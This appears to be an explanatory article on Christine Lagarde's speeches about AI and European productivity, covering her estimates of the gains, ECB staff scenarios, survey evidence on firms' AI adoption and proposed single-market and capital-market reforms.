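# Christine Lagarde on AI and European productivity

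## Why does the head of the ECB talk about AI and productivity?

Christine Lagarde is President of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. A lawyer by training, she was France's finance minister and then headed the International Monetary Fund before taking over the ECB in November 2019. She has spoken about generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces text, images or computer code, since at least August 2023. Since late 2024, she has linked AI in her speeches to an older worry, that productivity grows more slowly in Europe than in the United States. She argues that AI could help Europe narrow that gap if governments remove the obstacles that kept it from benefiting fully from the internet.

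### What productivity has to do with the ECB's mandate

The ECB's main task is price stability, which it defines as 2% inflation over the medium term. In her *Interview with Wall Street Journal* (2026), Lagarde described her mission slightly more broadly, as price stability, financial stability and the protection of the euro. Productivity is not on that list, but the ECB cannot judge where inflation is heading without a view of how much the economy can produce, and at what cost.

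In a speech to a conference of statisticians in Rome on 4 July 2024, Piero Cipollone, Lagarde's colleague on the ECB's Executive Board, explained how AI could affect prices. *Artificial intelligence* (Cipollone, 2024) starts with unit labour costs, the wages firms pay for each unit they produce. If hourly wages rise by 3% and output per hour by 1%, unit labour costs rise by about 2%. If output per hour doesn't change, they rise by the full 3%, and firms have more reason to raise prices. AI that made workers more productive would ease that pressure, which matters in a region whose working-age population is projected to fall by 19% by the end of the century. Cipollone said AI could also push prices up, because the electricity it uses could raise energy costs and pricing algorithms consistently learn to charge collusive prices without communicating with each other.

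Productivity also affects potential output, the amount an economy can produce without stoking inflation. When potential output grows faster, demand can grow faster before the ECB has to raise interest rates. The natural rate of interest, at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, would probably rise too, because firms would want to invest more. But if AI displaced many workers and widened inequality, Cipollone reasoned, people would save more as a precaution, which would put downward pressure on the natural rate. Central bankers have not settled which of these effects will be stronger. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, in the summer of 2026 could say with confidence whether AI would make central bankers' job easier or much harder.

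Almost everything Lagarde asks for on productivity is outside her powers, so she can only try to persuade those who can act. The ECB sets interest rates and supervises large banks, but it does not write company law, build power grids or run schools. In *Panel remarks about the European economy* (2026), given in Geneva on 19 August 2026, Lagarde called for an end to the national barriers that divide the EU's market for goods, services and capital, and she was clear about who has to act. A common legal form for companies is a proposal of the European Commission, and the capital-markets package is with the "co-legislators", the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. The ECB does have its own authority over bank supervision. According to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), she said that 109 banks had gone through stress tests for AI-powered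 cyberattacks and that she would write to chief executives to demand investment in resilience.

### Labour productivity, TFP, and two ways to state a gain

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. A haulage firm that buys its drivers larger lorries raises its labour productivity. If it finds better routes for the same drivers and lorries, it raises both its TFP and its labour productivity. In the standard accounting, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth plus capital's share of national income times the growth of capital per hour worked.

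In *The transformative power of AI*, her opening address to an ECB conference in Frankfurt on 1 April 2025, Lagarde pointed out that an economy can raise labour productivity by using less labour for the same output or by getting more output from the same labour. She added that the consequences for employment are vastly different.

Forecasters state the gains from a technology either as a growth effect, which is the extra growth each year in percentage points, or as a level effect, which is how much higher productivity is at the end of a period than it would otherwise have been, in per cent. If TFP starts at 100 and grows by 0.5% a year, the euro area's average over the decade before Lagarde spoke in Frankfurt, it reaches 105.1 after ten years. With an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth each year, it reaches 108.3, which is 3% higher. The same improvement can therefore be reported as a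 growth effect of 0.3 points a year or a level effect of 3%.

A rise in the level of productivity is easy to confuse with a rise in its growth rate. After Lagarde spoke in Vienna in September 2026, *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026), an article in the Austrian magazine *trend*, reported her as saying that AI could raise productivity by up to 4% over a decade. The summary at the top of the article described this as a rise of up to 4% in productivity *growth*. If productivity is 4% higher after ten years, that amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. A reader who took the summary to mean four extra percentage points every year would expect productivity to be almost 50% higher after a decade.

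### Her diagnosis of the slowdown

For about half a century after 1945, output per hour in western Europe climbed towards the American level. In the mid-1990s it began to fall behind again, as American firms built and sold the computers, software and online services that spread through the world economy.

Lagarde discussed the consequences in *The economic and human challenges of a transforming era* (Lagarde, 2024), a speech at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris on 18 November 2024. She began with the welfare state. The Industrial Revolution caused the hardships that welfare states were meant to relieve, but it also created the wealth and tax revenue that paid for them. She feared that Europe would keep its welfare obligations while becoming less able to generate income.

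Lagarde attributed the problem to what Europe makes and how it finances new firms. She borrowed the phrase "middle technology trap" to describe the EU's specialisation in technologies that date mostly from the last century. She said only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. In her view, Europe has enough talent, ideas and savings, but lacks a large enough digital market and capital markets that channel savings to entrepreneurs. More than a third of EU savings, or €11.5 trillion, is in cash and low-yielding bank deposits, compared with about a tenth in the United States. American venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young and risky companies, provide 55% of technology investment in Europe, while EU investors provide 15%.

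Bank deposits help to fund loans, so not all of this money is literally idle. But a loan is a poor way to finance a company that may well fail and has little to offer as security. Lagarde argued in *A Kantian shift for the capital markets union* (2023) that Europe cannot expect its banks to take so much risk on to their balance sheets. So her complaint is more about the kind of finance that savings turn into than about the amount.

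The Bernardins speech then links productivity to public finances. Slower productivity growth slows income growth, which reduces tax revenues. Debt ratios then rise, both because governments borrow more and because the economy is smaller than it would have been. Meanwhile, an ageing population will push up spending on pensions, and Lagarde cited an estimate that governments will need to spend more than €1 trillion a year on climate, innovation and defence. She warned that without higher productivity, Europe risks having less money for both social spending and its other ambitions.

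AI was a fairly small part of that speech. Lagarde said its effect on growth was "still uncertain", though it could be transformative. She spent more time on jobs, citing ECB staff estimates that about a quarter of jobs in European countries are highly exposed to automation by AI and a further third moderately exposed. Less than five months later, in Frankfurt, she still did not claim to know how fast AI would change the economy, but she now wanted Europe to act on the assumption that it faced an economic revolution.

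Her main reason was the experience with the internet. In the same address, she said that the technology sector accounts for about two-thirds of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States since 2000. She gave no source for the figure. Her colleague Cipollone had cited Mario Draghi, Lagarde's predecessor at the ECB, for the view that, excluding the technology sector, EU productivity growth over the past twenty years would have equalled the American rate. That would make the sector responsible for the whole difference in growth, rather than about two-thirds of the gap. The two estimates may rest on different periods or definitions of the sector, but in both, most of the divergence comes from technology.

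Lagarde has explained Europe's losses in the last digital revolution in more than one way, and the explanations suggest different lessons for AI. In *The transformative power of AI* (2025), a second speech with almost the same title, given in Bratislava on 24 November 2025, she said that Europeans had been "slow adopters". In Geneva, she attributed the loss to companies elsewhere capturing a disproportionate share of the commercial gains. Adopting AI faster would remedy a loss caused by slow adoption, but it would recover only part of a loss caused mainly by not owning the companies that sold the technology. Cipollone leaned towards the second explanation, saying that the productivity gains from information technology stayed concentrated in that sector and went primarily to countries with large, successful technology firms.

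In Geneva, Lagarde also put the slowdown in a wider context, saying that Europe's post-war growth rested on three pillars, all of which are weakening.

One pillar was expanding world trade. Trade makes up roughly twice as large a share of GDP in Europe as in the United States, so Europe has more to lose when trade is restricted, and governments around the world introduced more than 2,500 trade restrictions in the first ten months of 2025. Another pillar was strength in mid-technology manufacturing, helped by fairly cheap energy. China now competes directly with the euro area in close to 40% of the sectors where the euro area has a comparative advantage, up from around 25% in the early 2000s. EU electricity prices for energy-intensive industries in 2025 were on average more than twice those in the United States and about 50% above those in China. The last pillar was a stable international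 order under American military protection, which let firms organise their supply chains for efficiency without worrying much about losing a supplier. As firms lose that confidence, they invest less.

These pillars explain why closing the gap with the United States has become more urgent, but not why Europe fell behind. The gap opened while trade was still expanding, Russian gas was still flowing and the American security guarantee was hardly in question. As long as exports of cars and machinery did well, Europe could live with a weak technology sector. Now that foreign demand is less dependable, more of its growth has to come from higher productivity at home. Domestic demand already accounted for all of the euro area's 1.5% growth in 2025, and Lagarde's stated aim is to make that growth more durable.

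In *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, a lecture in Bologna on 5 March 2026, Lagarde said that AI could dramatically raise growth potential, while the break-up of the world economy into rival blocs could dramatically lower it. She argued that policymakers cannot treat the two separately, because AI depends on chips, minerals and markets that no single country controls.

### How AI entered her speeches

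Lagarde said much less about AI in 2023 than her later statements might suggest. She brought up generative AI in *Policymaking in an age of shifts and breaks* (2023), her speech on 25 August at Jackson Hole, the yearly meeting of central bankers in Wyoming, but only in a passage on the labour market, and she did not say that AI would raise productivity. She expected it, like earlier technological revolutions, to destroy some jobs and create others. She cited an estimate that over a quarter of jobs in rich countries depend on skills that machines could easily take over, but also ECB research showing that occupations more exposed to AI had grown as a share of employment in most European countries over the previous decade.

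*A Kantian shift*, Lagarde's speech to a banking congress in Frankfurt on 17 November 2023, is about the capital markets union, the EU's long-running attempt to merge its national markets for shares and bonds. She did not mention AI. The closest she came was to say that ageing societies will need new technologies to produce more with fewer workers, and that digitalisation will help. She also noted that the EU's venture capital market was one-fifth the size of the American one. She returned to the capital markets union in *Follow the money*, her speech to the same congress in 2024.

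In April 2025 Lagarde said she had been arguing "for some time" that Europe's small venture capital industry is a major hindrance to building large AI models in the EU, and she cited the 2023 speech in support. She had already been arguing that venture capital was too scarce, but applying the argument to AI was new. She wanted integrated capital markets before she gave AI as a reason for them. That does not make either argument wrong, but it means her support for the reform does not depend on AI turning out as she hopes.

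### Her main speeches on AI

- 25 August 2023, Jackson Hole: generative AI is likely to destroy some jobs and create new ones.
- 18 November 2024, Paris: Europe must raise its productivity to pay for its social model, and must prepare workers for AI.
- 1 April 2025, Frankfurt: Europe should act as though AI were an economic revolution, because underestimating it is the greater risk.
- 24 November 2025, Bratislava: Europe has missed the chance to lead in AI but can still gain as a "strong second mover", by using the technology widely and well.
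- 5 March 2026, Bologna: the gains from AI depend on keeping the world economy connected.
- 17 June 2026, Venice: dependence on a handful of foreign companies leaves Europe deeply vulnerable, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU: Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI*.
- 19 August 2026, Geneva: divided markets for goods, services and capital hold back the spread of AI.
- 14 September 2026, Vienna: Europe must become a producer of AI, according to Reuters' *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns* (2026); the ECB published the speech as *A new age of capital* (2026).
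- 1 October 2026: Europe needs its own AI capacity so as not to depend on a switch that others control, as reported in Lecourrier.vn's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026).

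## How large does she expect the gains to be, and how soon?

Lagarde relies on other economists' estimates of the gains from AI, and she has switched sources more than once. Since April 2025, her figures have ranged from about 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

### Her figures in 2025 and 2026

In Frankfurt in April 2025, Lagarde gave a low and a high estimate of how much AI could raise productivity growth. The low estimate, from a paper the economist Antonin Bergeaud presented at the ECB's annual forum in 2024, was that AI would add around 0.3 percentage points a year to euro area total factor productivity (TFP) growth over ten years. TFP had been growing by only 0.5% a year, so that would raise its growth rate by more than half. Lagarde said even estimates at the lower end "would be a game changer for Europe". The high estimate, 1.5 points a year if firms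 adopt AI widely, came from a 2023 report by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. It measures labour productivity, not TFP, so it is not strictly comparable with Bergeaud's.

Less than eight months later, in Bratislava, Lagarde used a June 2024 working paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. They based the range on earlier technologies. The increase would be about 1.3 points if AI did for Europe what electricity did in the 1920s, and closer to 0.8 if it followed the American digital boom of the late 1990s.

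Lagarde described 0.8 points as a lower bound, although it is more than twice the low estimate she gave in April. New research does not explain the increase, because Aghion and Bunel's paper was already about ten months old when she spoke in Frankfurt. Aghion and Bunel also made a separate estimate by adding up AI's effects on individual tasks. In *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, reported that the median of this estimate was 0.68 points a year, below Lagarde's lower bound.

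In Bologna in March 2026 she returned to a high figure, citing estimates of up to 1.5 percentage points a year, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. In Vienna in September she gave a total gain of up to 4% over a decade. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce* reported her saying that this gain depended on rapid adoption and would have "transformative" effects on public finances. She compared it with an estimate in Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness that a 2% rise over a similar period could cover up to a third of the fiscal cost of Europe's strategic investments. If the savings grow in proportion, a 4% rise would cover up to two-thirds.

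The table converts her figures to the same terms, compounding each growth effect over ten years.

| Speech | Basis of the figure | Extra growth each year | Productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bergeaud | 0.3 points | 3% higher |
| April 2025 | Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 16% higher |
| November 2025 | American digital boom | 0.8 points | 8% higher |
| November 2025 | Electricity in the 1920s | 1.3 points | 14% higher |
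| March 2026 | Highest estimate cited in Bologna | 1.5 points | 16% higher |
| September 2026 | Rapid adoption of AI | up to 0.4 points | up to 4% higher |

The highest gain Lagarde suggested in Vienna, 4%, is therefore about half the lowest she had suggested in Bratislava, 8%. The actual difference may be somewhat smaller. The 4% matches an ECB staff estimate for TFP, and when TFP rises, firms usually find it worth investing more as well. If capital earns a third of national income and firms expand it in line with output, a 4% rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by about 6%. If the November range refers to labour productivity, that is about a quarter less than the 8%.

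In a panel discussion covered in Arab News' *From machinery to digitization*, Lagarde said AI will deliver productivity gains, "the amount of which is questionable".

### Adding up the gains task by task

Bergeaud's estimate comes from what Lagarde called a "widely accepted methodology". Economists who use this task-based method divide the economy's work into tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a complaint. They then multiply three numbers:

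- the share of tasks, weighted by their value, that AI could do or help with;
- the share of those tasks on which using AI would pay;
- the fraction of the cost that AI saves on each task.

The result is the rise in TFP. For example, a 10% cost saving on tasks that make up 5% of GDP raises TFP by about 0.5%.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this method to reach one of the lowest estimates. He assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years, which amounts to 4.6% of the economy. He expected AI to save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour accounts for a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

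Aghion and Bunel put higher values from other studies into the same formula. Their median of 0.68 percentage points a year adds up to about 7% over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's result. The formula multiplies three numbers, so slightly more than doubling each of Acemoglu's values would be enough to produce this difference. For illustration, the gain would be nearly 7% if AI could help with 44% of tasks, half of those were worth automating and the saving was 31% of total costs.

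Acemoglu's 23% figure is probably his weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which firms often have to pay to adapt to each use. Workers can instruct a language model in ordinary words, so it costs less to set up and more tasks should be worth handing to it.

His figure for cost savings is close to the average of two early experiments, both of which Lane also cited. In one, access to ChatGPT cut the time people spent on mid-level professional writing tasks by 40%. In the other, more than 5,000 customer-support agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour when they had an AI assistant. Both experiments used systems that are now several generations old, and economists' judgements about which tasks AI could do date from 2023 and 2024. By March 2026, Lane was describing agentic AI, systems that carry out work themselves and may increasingly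 act independently. As AI can do more tasks and do them better, the older estimates of exposure and savings are likely to prove too low.

Some estimates that Lagarde has not used are also higher than Acemoglu's. Lane cited a 2025 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which put the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries with high exposure to AI and widespread adoption, such as the United States and Britain. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey suggested that AI, together with wider automation, could add as much as 3.4 points a year.

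### The ECB's own estimate

ECB staff treat the speed of adoption as central to their calculation. In the scenarios Lane presented in March 2026, they assumed that AI makes workers 40% more productive on the tasks it affects, and that these tasks account for 40% or 50% of GDP. In some variants, that share rises by ten percentage points over the decade.

In the slow case, adoption follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies and reaches 40% of employees after ten years. This adds around 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the fast case, adoption follows the early spread of ChatGPT, reaching 26% after two years and 40% after three, with smaller increases after that. This adds 0.3 to 0.4 points a year.

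Multiplying the lowest inputs in the slow case (40% of GDP, 40% of employees and a 40% improvement) would give a gain of 6.4% over ten years, about three times the staff's result. The staff must therefore discount the gains in some other way, perhaps because AI helps with only part of the work in an exposed job. The size of that discount matters as much to the estimate as the speed of adoption.

Boris Vujčić, the ECB's Vice-President, repeated the estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 points in Paris on 4 December 2026, with roughly half as much if adoption is slower (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). By then, more than half of euro area workers already used AI in their jobs. The slower scenario assumes adoption takes ten years to reach 40%, so it is out of date on how many people use AI, but its estimate of the gains could still hold if most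 of them use it only lightly. Vujčić said the benefits would depend on how effectively firms use the technology and how widely they share it across the economy (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth*).

The staff estimate, like the Vienna speech, has led to confusion between the level of productivity and its growth rate. In a March 2026 Reuters report on Lane's speech, *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years*, Canepa wrote that AI could lift productivity growth by more than four percentage points over the next decade. Those four points are the total extra growth over ten years. Radiocor's report from Vienna correctly referred to the level of productivity.

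*Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a very different calculation, which Lane presented in October 2026. ECB economists simulated a 30% rise in total factor productivity in IT services in every country. In the simulation, euro area output was 3.8% higher by 2030, real wages were 4.3% higher and employment in the IT sector was 4.4% lower. Lane stressed that this was not a prediction, but it does show that a very large improvement in one sector could raise output across the economy within a few years.

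### Why the gains could take decades

In Bratislava, Lagarde began with the American economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. She thought the same was true of AI, whose overall effect was "still barely visible in the data" despite a surge of investment.

One explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues formalised. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise its records and procedures for AI. Its measured output per worker falls by about 10%, because statisticians do not count the reorganisation as output. When the reorganisation pays off some years later, output rises without a matching increase in measured capital. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. Lagarde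 said in April 2025 that AI was still in the early phase of the curve. She may be right, but productivity figures would also be weak at this stage if the gains were never going to come.

Lagarde noted that electricity took around thirty years to have a clear effect across the economy. Power companies had to build grids, manufacturers had to redesign their factories and workers had to move to new tasks. At first, many factories used an electric motor simply to replace the steam engine that drove all their machines through shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

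This history makes her figure of 1.3 points harder to use as a forecast. The boom of the 1920s came after the long wait for grids and new factories. If AI followed electricity in timing as well as size, Europe would not get the extra growth until the early 2050s. Her figure of 0.8 points comes from the US boom of the late 1990s, which came about a decade after Solow's remark and which Europe largely missed. Both comparisons may help in judging how large the gains could become, but neither gives much reason to expect them in the next ten years.

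### Her reasons for expecting a faster path

Lagarde believes AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, partly because it can speed up research. AI systems can use their own output to improve, she said, and they make new ideas cheaper to produce. Her example was biology, where scientists worked out the structures of about 200,000 proteins in fifty years, and AI then predicted more than 200 million in about one. She also cited a 2022 study by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, who found that research using AI could double recent American productivity growth, to between 1.6% and 2.4% a year.

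Faster research could also make productivity gains continue for longer. When AI makes an existing task cheaper, productivity rises to a new level and then stops rising unless there are further improvements, whereas a steady flow of new ideas from AI can sustain faster growth. An extra 0.4 points of growth a year raises productivity by 4% after ten years and by almost 13% after thirty. The task-based method measures savings on existing work and largely leaves out new discoveries, so if Lagarde is right about research, the 4% she gave in Vienna is probably too low.

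The protein example is strong evidence that AI can speed up one step of research. Productivity rises only after people have turned the discovery into something they can use, and for a new medicine that still means years of trials. Lane calls this the "weakest link" constraint, because tasks that remain hard to automate limit how much the economy gains from automating the others. He reported that euro area firms use AI mainly to improve their processes and less often to support research and innovation. Europe can still benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, though it will pay for some of them. Euro area payments to owners of intellectual property in the United States have increased fivefold in a decade.

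Lagarde's other reason is that AI runs on devices people already own and responds to ordinary language, so users do not have to wait for a new network or learn to program. She accepted that Europe lacks computing capacity, but argued that this holds back the development of models more than their use.

The evidence on take-up supports her. Lane said the internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach the share of workers that AI had reached by 2025. He also cited research by Hemanth Asirvatham, Elliott Mokski and Andrei Shleifer, who found that the time between a technology's invention and its adoption has shortened in recent decades.

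But limited access was only one of the things that delayed the gains from electricity. Europe already has computers and networks, so it can avoid much of the equivalent of building a power grid. Firms still have to redesign their work and move employees to new tasks, and Lane said that adoption and reorganisation by firms have historically been the main way such technologies raise productivity. Only 7% of euro area firms in the ECB's survey used AI significantly. Lagarde has good grounds to expect people to start using AI faster than they took up electricity or computers, but weaker grounds to expect firms to reorganise faster.

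### Whether the gains have begun

In February 2026, three months after saying that the effect of AI was barely visible in the data, Lagarde told a committee of the European Parliament: "What we are seeing for the moment is that it's increasing productivity." She added that the ECB was not yet seeing the waves of redundancies that people feared, Cyprus Mail reported.

The two statements can both be true if some firms are already gaining but their gains are still too small to stand out in economy-wide figures. Firm-level research that Lane cited the following month suggests this is happening. It found that adopting AI had raised productivity at EU firms by 4%, with no adverse effect on employment. Lane attributed the gain to capital deepening, meaning that workers had more capital to work with. The finding is therefore better evidence of higher labour productivity than of higher TFP, the measure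 in the staff scenarios.

This 4% applies to firms that use AI, whereas the 4% in Vienna was for the whole economy. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. If those firms produced a fifth of output, a 4% gain among them would raise overall productivity by about 0.8%. The effect could be larger, because big firms are more likely to use AI. But even a somewhat larger gain, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

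Workers report much larger benefits. In the ECB's 2026 consumer survey, 52% of employed respondents used AI at work, and the median user reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7% of working time, according to EconoTimes. If the median were typical of all users and they turned every hour saved into extra output, euro area productivity would already be about 4% higher. In Vienna, Lagarde said Europe might gain that much in a decade. Yet in October 2026, Lane still considered the longer-term effects on productivity uncertain. Some workers may overestimate the time they save, and others may spend it checking the AI's work or working less hard. The gains Lagarde described to Parliament are real for at least some firms, but the evidence does not yet show how much they have added to euro area productivity.

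## What must change before European firms and workers benefit?

AI can raise productivity across Europe only if firms use it in a large part of their work. Lagarde sees obstacles in national barriers inside the Single Market, too little capital for growing companies, weak institutions, data that firms keep to themselves and a skills shortage. Her colleague Lane also emphasised adoption when he spoke in San Francisco on 30 October 2026. He said that the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so what matters for Europe is how it adopts them (Europe Data, *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane*, 2026).

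### Most firms have tried AI, but few rely on it

The ECB regularly surveys euro area firms about their finances and now also asks them about AI. For the last quarter of 2025, the ECB (2026) reported that 38% of firms made moderate or significant use of AI and 33% made very infrequent or experimental use. Only 7% were significant users, so about 31% were moderate users. The remaining firms, about 29%, did not use AI.

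In *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don’t?*, a post on the ECB's blog, Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026) write that AI adoption is rising rapidly, but the intensive use that brings gains to the whole economy remains rare. A firm whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, and so does an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI, but only the insurer is likely to see much change in output per hour.

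The number of firms using AI will probably keep rising. Nearly half of the firms that did not use AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026). If they all did, about 85% of firms would use AI, but the share of intensive users might not change.

Young firms are furthest ahead in using AI. Among firms less than five years old, 56% make moderate or significant use of it, compared with about 45% of large firms, and significant use is twice as common among young firms as across the survey. Intensive users also tend to be small service companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find*. A new company can design its procedures around AI from the start instead of having to change ones that already work. But small, young companies produce only a modest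 part of Europe's output, so they will have to grow, or older firms reorganise, to raise productivity across the economy.

AI use also differs between countries. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues used answers from about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. More than 80% of firms in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria used AI, but fewer than 65% did in Italy and Ireland, as Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reported. The Italian and Irish governments may first need to persuade more firms to start using AI, while the Dutch, Finnish and Austrian governments have more to gain from helping existing users do more with it.

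### Europe is behind the United States

In Bratislava in November 2025, Lagarde said that European firms were adopting generative AI "on a similar scale" to American ones. She cited the ECB's conversations with large European companies, many of which were investing heavily in databases, cloud services and AI. Those conversations could not show what American firms were doing, and she cited no survey for the comparison.

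A few months later, the economist Alexander Bick and four colleagues published a more direct test, summarised in the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026). They surveyed workers in the United States and in Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. They also compared official surveys of firms, whose results appear in Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026).

| Measure | United States | Europe |
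|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% on average, from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain |
| Share of all working hours spent using AI, early 2026 | 5.2% | about 2.6% in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands; under 1.8% in Germany, France and Italy |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services, 2025 | 7% | 4% |

The gap is wider in hours of use than in users because American workers who use AI also use it more. The figures for firms are less reliable, since the American and European surveys use different questions about AI. Lagarde's claim may hold for the large companies the ECB talks to, but it was too favourable as a description of European firms in general.

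The ECB's consumer survey can't be compared directly with Bick's. Its figure of 52% for AI use at work is higher than his for the United States, but it is also far higher than his for any European country, so the two surveys must differ in their questions, samples or timing. Only surveys that use the same questions on both sides of the Atlantic can show whether Europe or the United States is ahead.

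Official figures for firms' AI use vary even more within Europe. Eurostat asks whether a firm uses any of eight specific technologies, such as speech or image recognition. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden do, but fewer than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania. Since 2023, the countries that adopted AI early have tended to pull further ahead.

Bick and his colleagues also found that productivity growth had sped up more in American industries with more AI users. When the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity had grown by 2.9 points more, relative to its earlier trend, between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the 11-point gap in users would give the United States a lead of 3.2 points. This is almost as much in three years as Lagarde expected for Europe in ten when she spoke in Vienna, so AI is unlikely to account for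 all of it. The researchers warn that industries may have adopted AI more because they were already doing well.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues attribute an important share of Europe's lag to differences in who works and in what kinds of firms they work for. They also find that AI use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Lagarde's conditions mostly concern markets, money and law, but managers can encourage staff to use AI before any of these change.

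### Competition that stops at national borders

In Geneva in August 2026, Lagarde argued that firms adopt new technology partly because they fear their rivals will. She cited research on euro area firms by Ursel Baumann and colleagues, who found that when the share of domestic competitors a firm believes are investing in AI rises by 1 percentage point, the firm's own expected AI investment rate rises by about 0.6 points.

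Suppose a German machine builder thinks 30% of its German competitors are investing in AI, then learns that the figure is 40%. On this estimate, it would raise its own planned AI investment rate by about six percentage points. That is a very large response if the study measures the rate as a share of a firm's investment, because euro area firms expected to put an average of about 9% of their investment into AI in 2026. The same news about French competitors would have little effect, because firms respond mainly to rivals in their own country.

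Lagarde concluded that removing barriers in the Single Market would spread the competitive pressure across Europe. That is plausible, since a German firm has more reason to watch a French rival if that rival can easily take its customers. But firms may also follow domestic rivals because they can learn from them. They hire each other's staff, use the same suppliers and read the same trade press. According to Lagarde, Baumann and colleagues argue for lowering barriers to knowledge-sharing between regions. If learning explains most of the effect, common rules for selling goods and services will help less than she hopes, and firms will benefit more from exchanging staff and know-how.

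The figure also depends on what firms believe about their rivals. A manager who is enthusiastic about AI may both plan to invest and assume that rivals are doing the same. Unless the researchers ruled this out, some of the 0.6 points could reflect that enthusiasm, which a more open market would not change.

Lagarde's main example of reform is EU Inc., an optional legal form for companies that would be the same in every member state. At present, a start-up that expands from Lyon to Munich and Milan may have to set up companies under German and Italian law, each with its own paperwork. With EU Inc., it could incorporate once and operate under one set of company rules throughout the EU. Investors would also have only one legal form to understand.

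EU Inc. would help new companies most. A machine builder founded in 1960 already has its subsidiaries, and a new legal form would not remove national differences in product rules or professional licences. Lagarde acknowledged that EU Inc. addresses only part of the problem and that existing firms need the wider barriers to fall. It was still a proposal when she spoke in August, and the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on it before any company can use it.

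### Money for companies that want to grow

European start-ups fall behind in funding as they grow. In Geneva, Lagarde cited figures from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, on fast-growing companies in the EU and San Francisco. The two groups raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by their tenth year the EU companies have raised about 50% less. About 12% of the EU companies have moved outside the EU, most often to the United States.

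The funding gap appears late because companies need much larger sums once they have a product that sells. A national fund can invest a few million euros in a young company, but far fewer European funds can invest a hundred million. The founders may then sell to an American buyer or move to where the investors are.

San Francisco is a demanding comparison because it has the world's deepest venture capital market. A comparison with companies in Chicago or Atlanta might show a smaller gap. The 50% figure also does not show that scarce capital is the cause. European companies may raise less because they have less chance of growing quickly in a divided market. Lagarde accepts that the two problems reinforce each other, since divided markets make growth less profitable and divided finance makes it harder to finance. If so, integrating capital markets alone would close only part of the gap.

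Growth capital also matters more for companies that sell AI than for those that use it. A bakery chain doesn't need venture capital to buy software that forecasts demand. Lane said in October that companies still finance AI-related activity mainly from their own resources, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Banks are lending for it too, and AI-related borrowing accounts for about a quarter of the growth in credit to businesses, according to Stanciuc's report on Vujčić's December speech. The shortage of growth capital is therefore a better explanation for why Europe has few large technology companies than for why a typical European firm uses AI only lightly.

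Lagarde wants the EU to adopt the market integration package that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. It would make it easier for exchanges, settlement systems and investment funds to work across borders, and give the EU's securities regulator direct supervision of the most important exchanges and clearing houses. Larger, more connected markets should make it cheaper to pool savings and easier for early investors to sell their shares. The effect on start-ups would be indirect, because the package would not by itself create the large pension funds that supply much of America's venture capital.

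In March 2026, EU leaders called on the Parliament and the Council to agree on the package by the end of the year. Companies would wait longer for any benefit, since regulators and exchanges need time to put new rules into effect.

### Courts, regulation and shared data

Lagarde's largest figure is for the effect of better public institutions. In Frankfurt in April 2025, she cited ECB research by Bothner and colleagues, who estimated that raising the average quality of EU institutions to the level of best practice would increase the share of investment going to sectors that use AI intensively by more than 10 percentage points.

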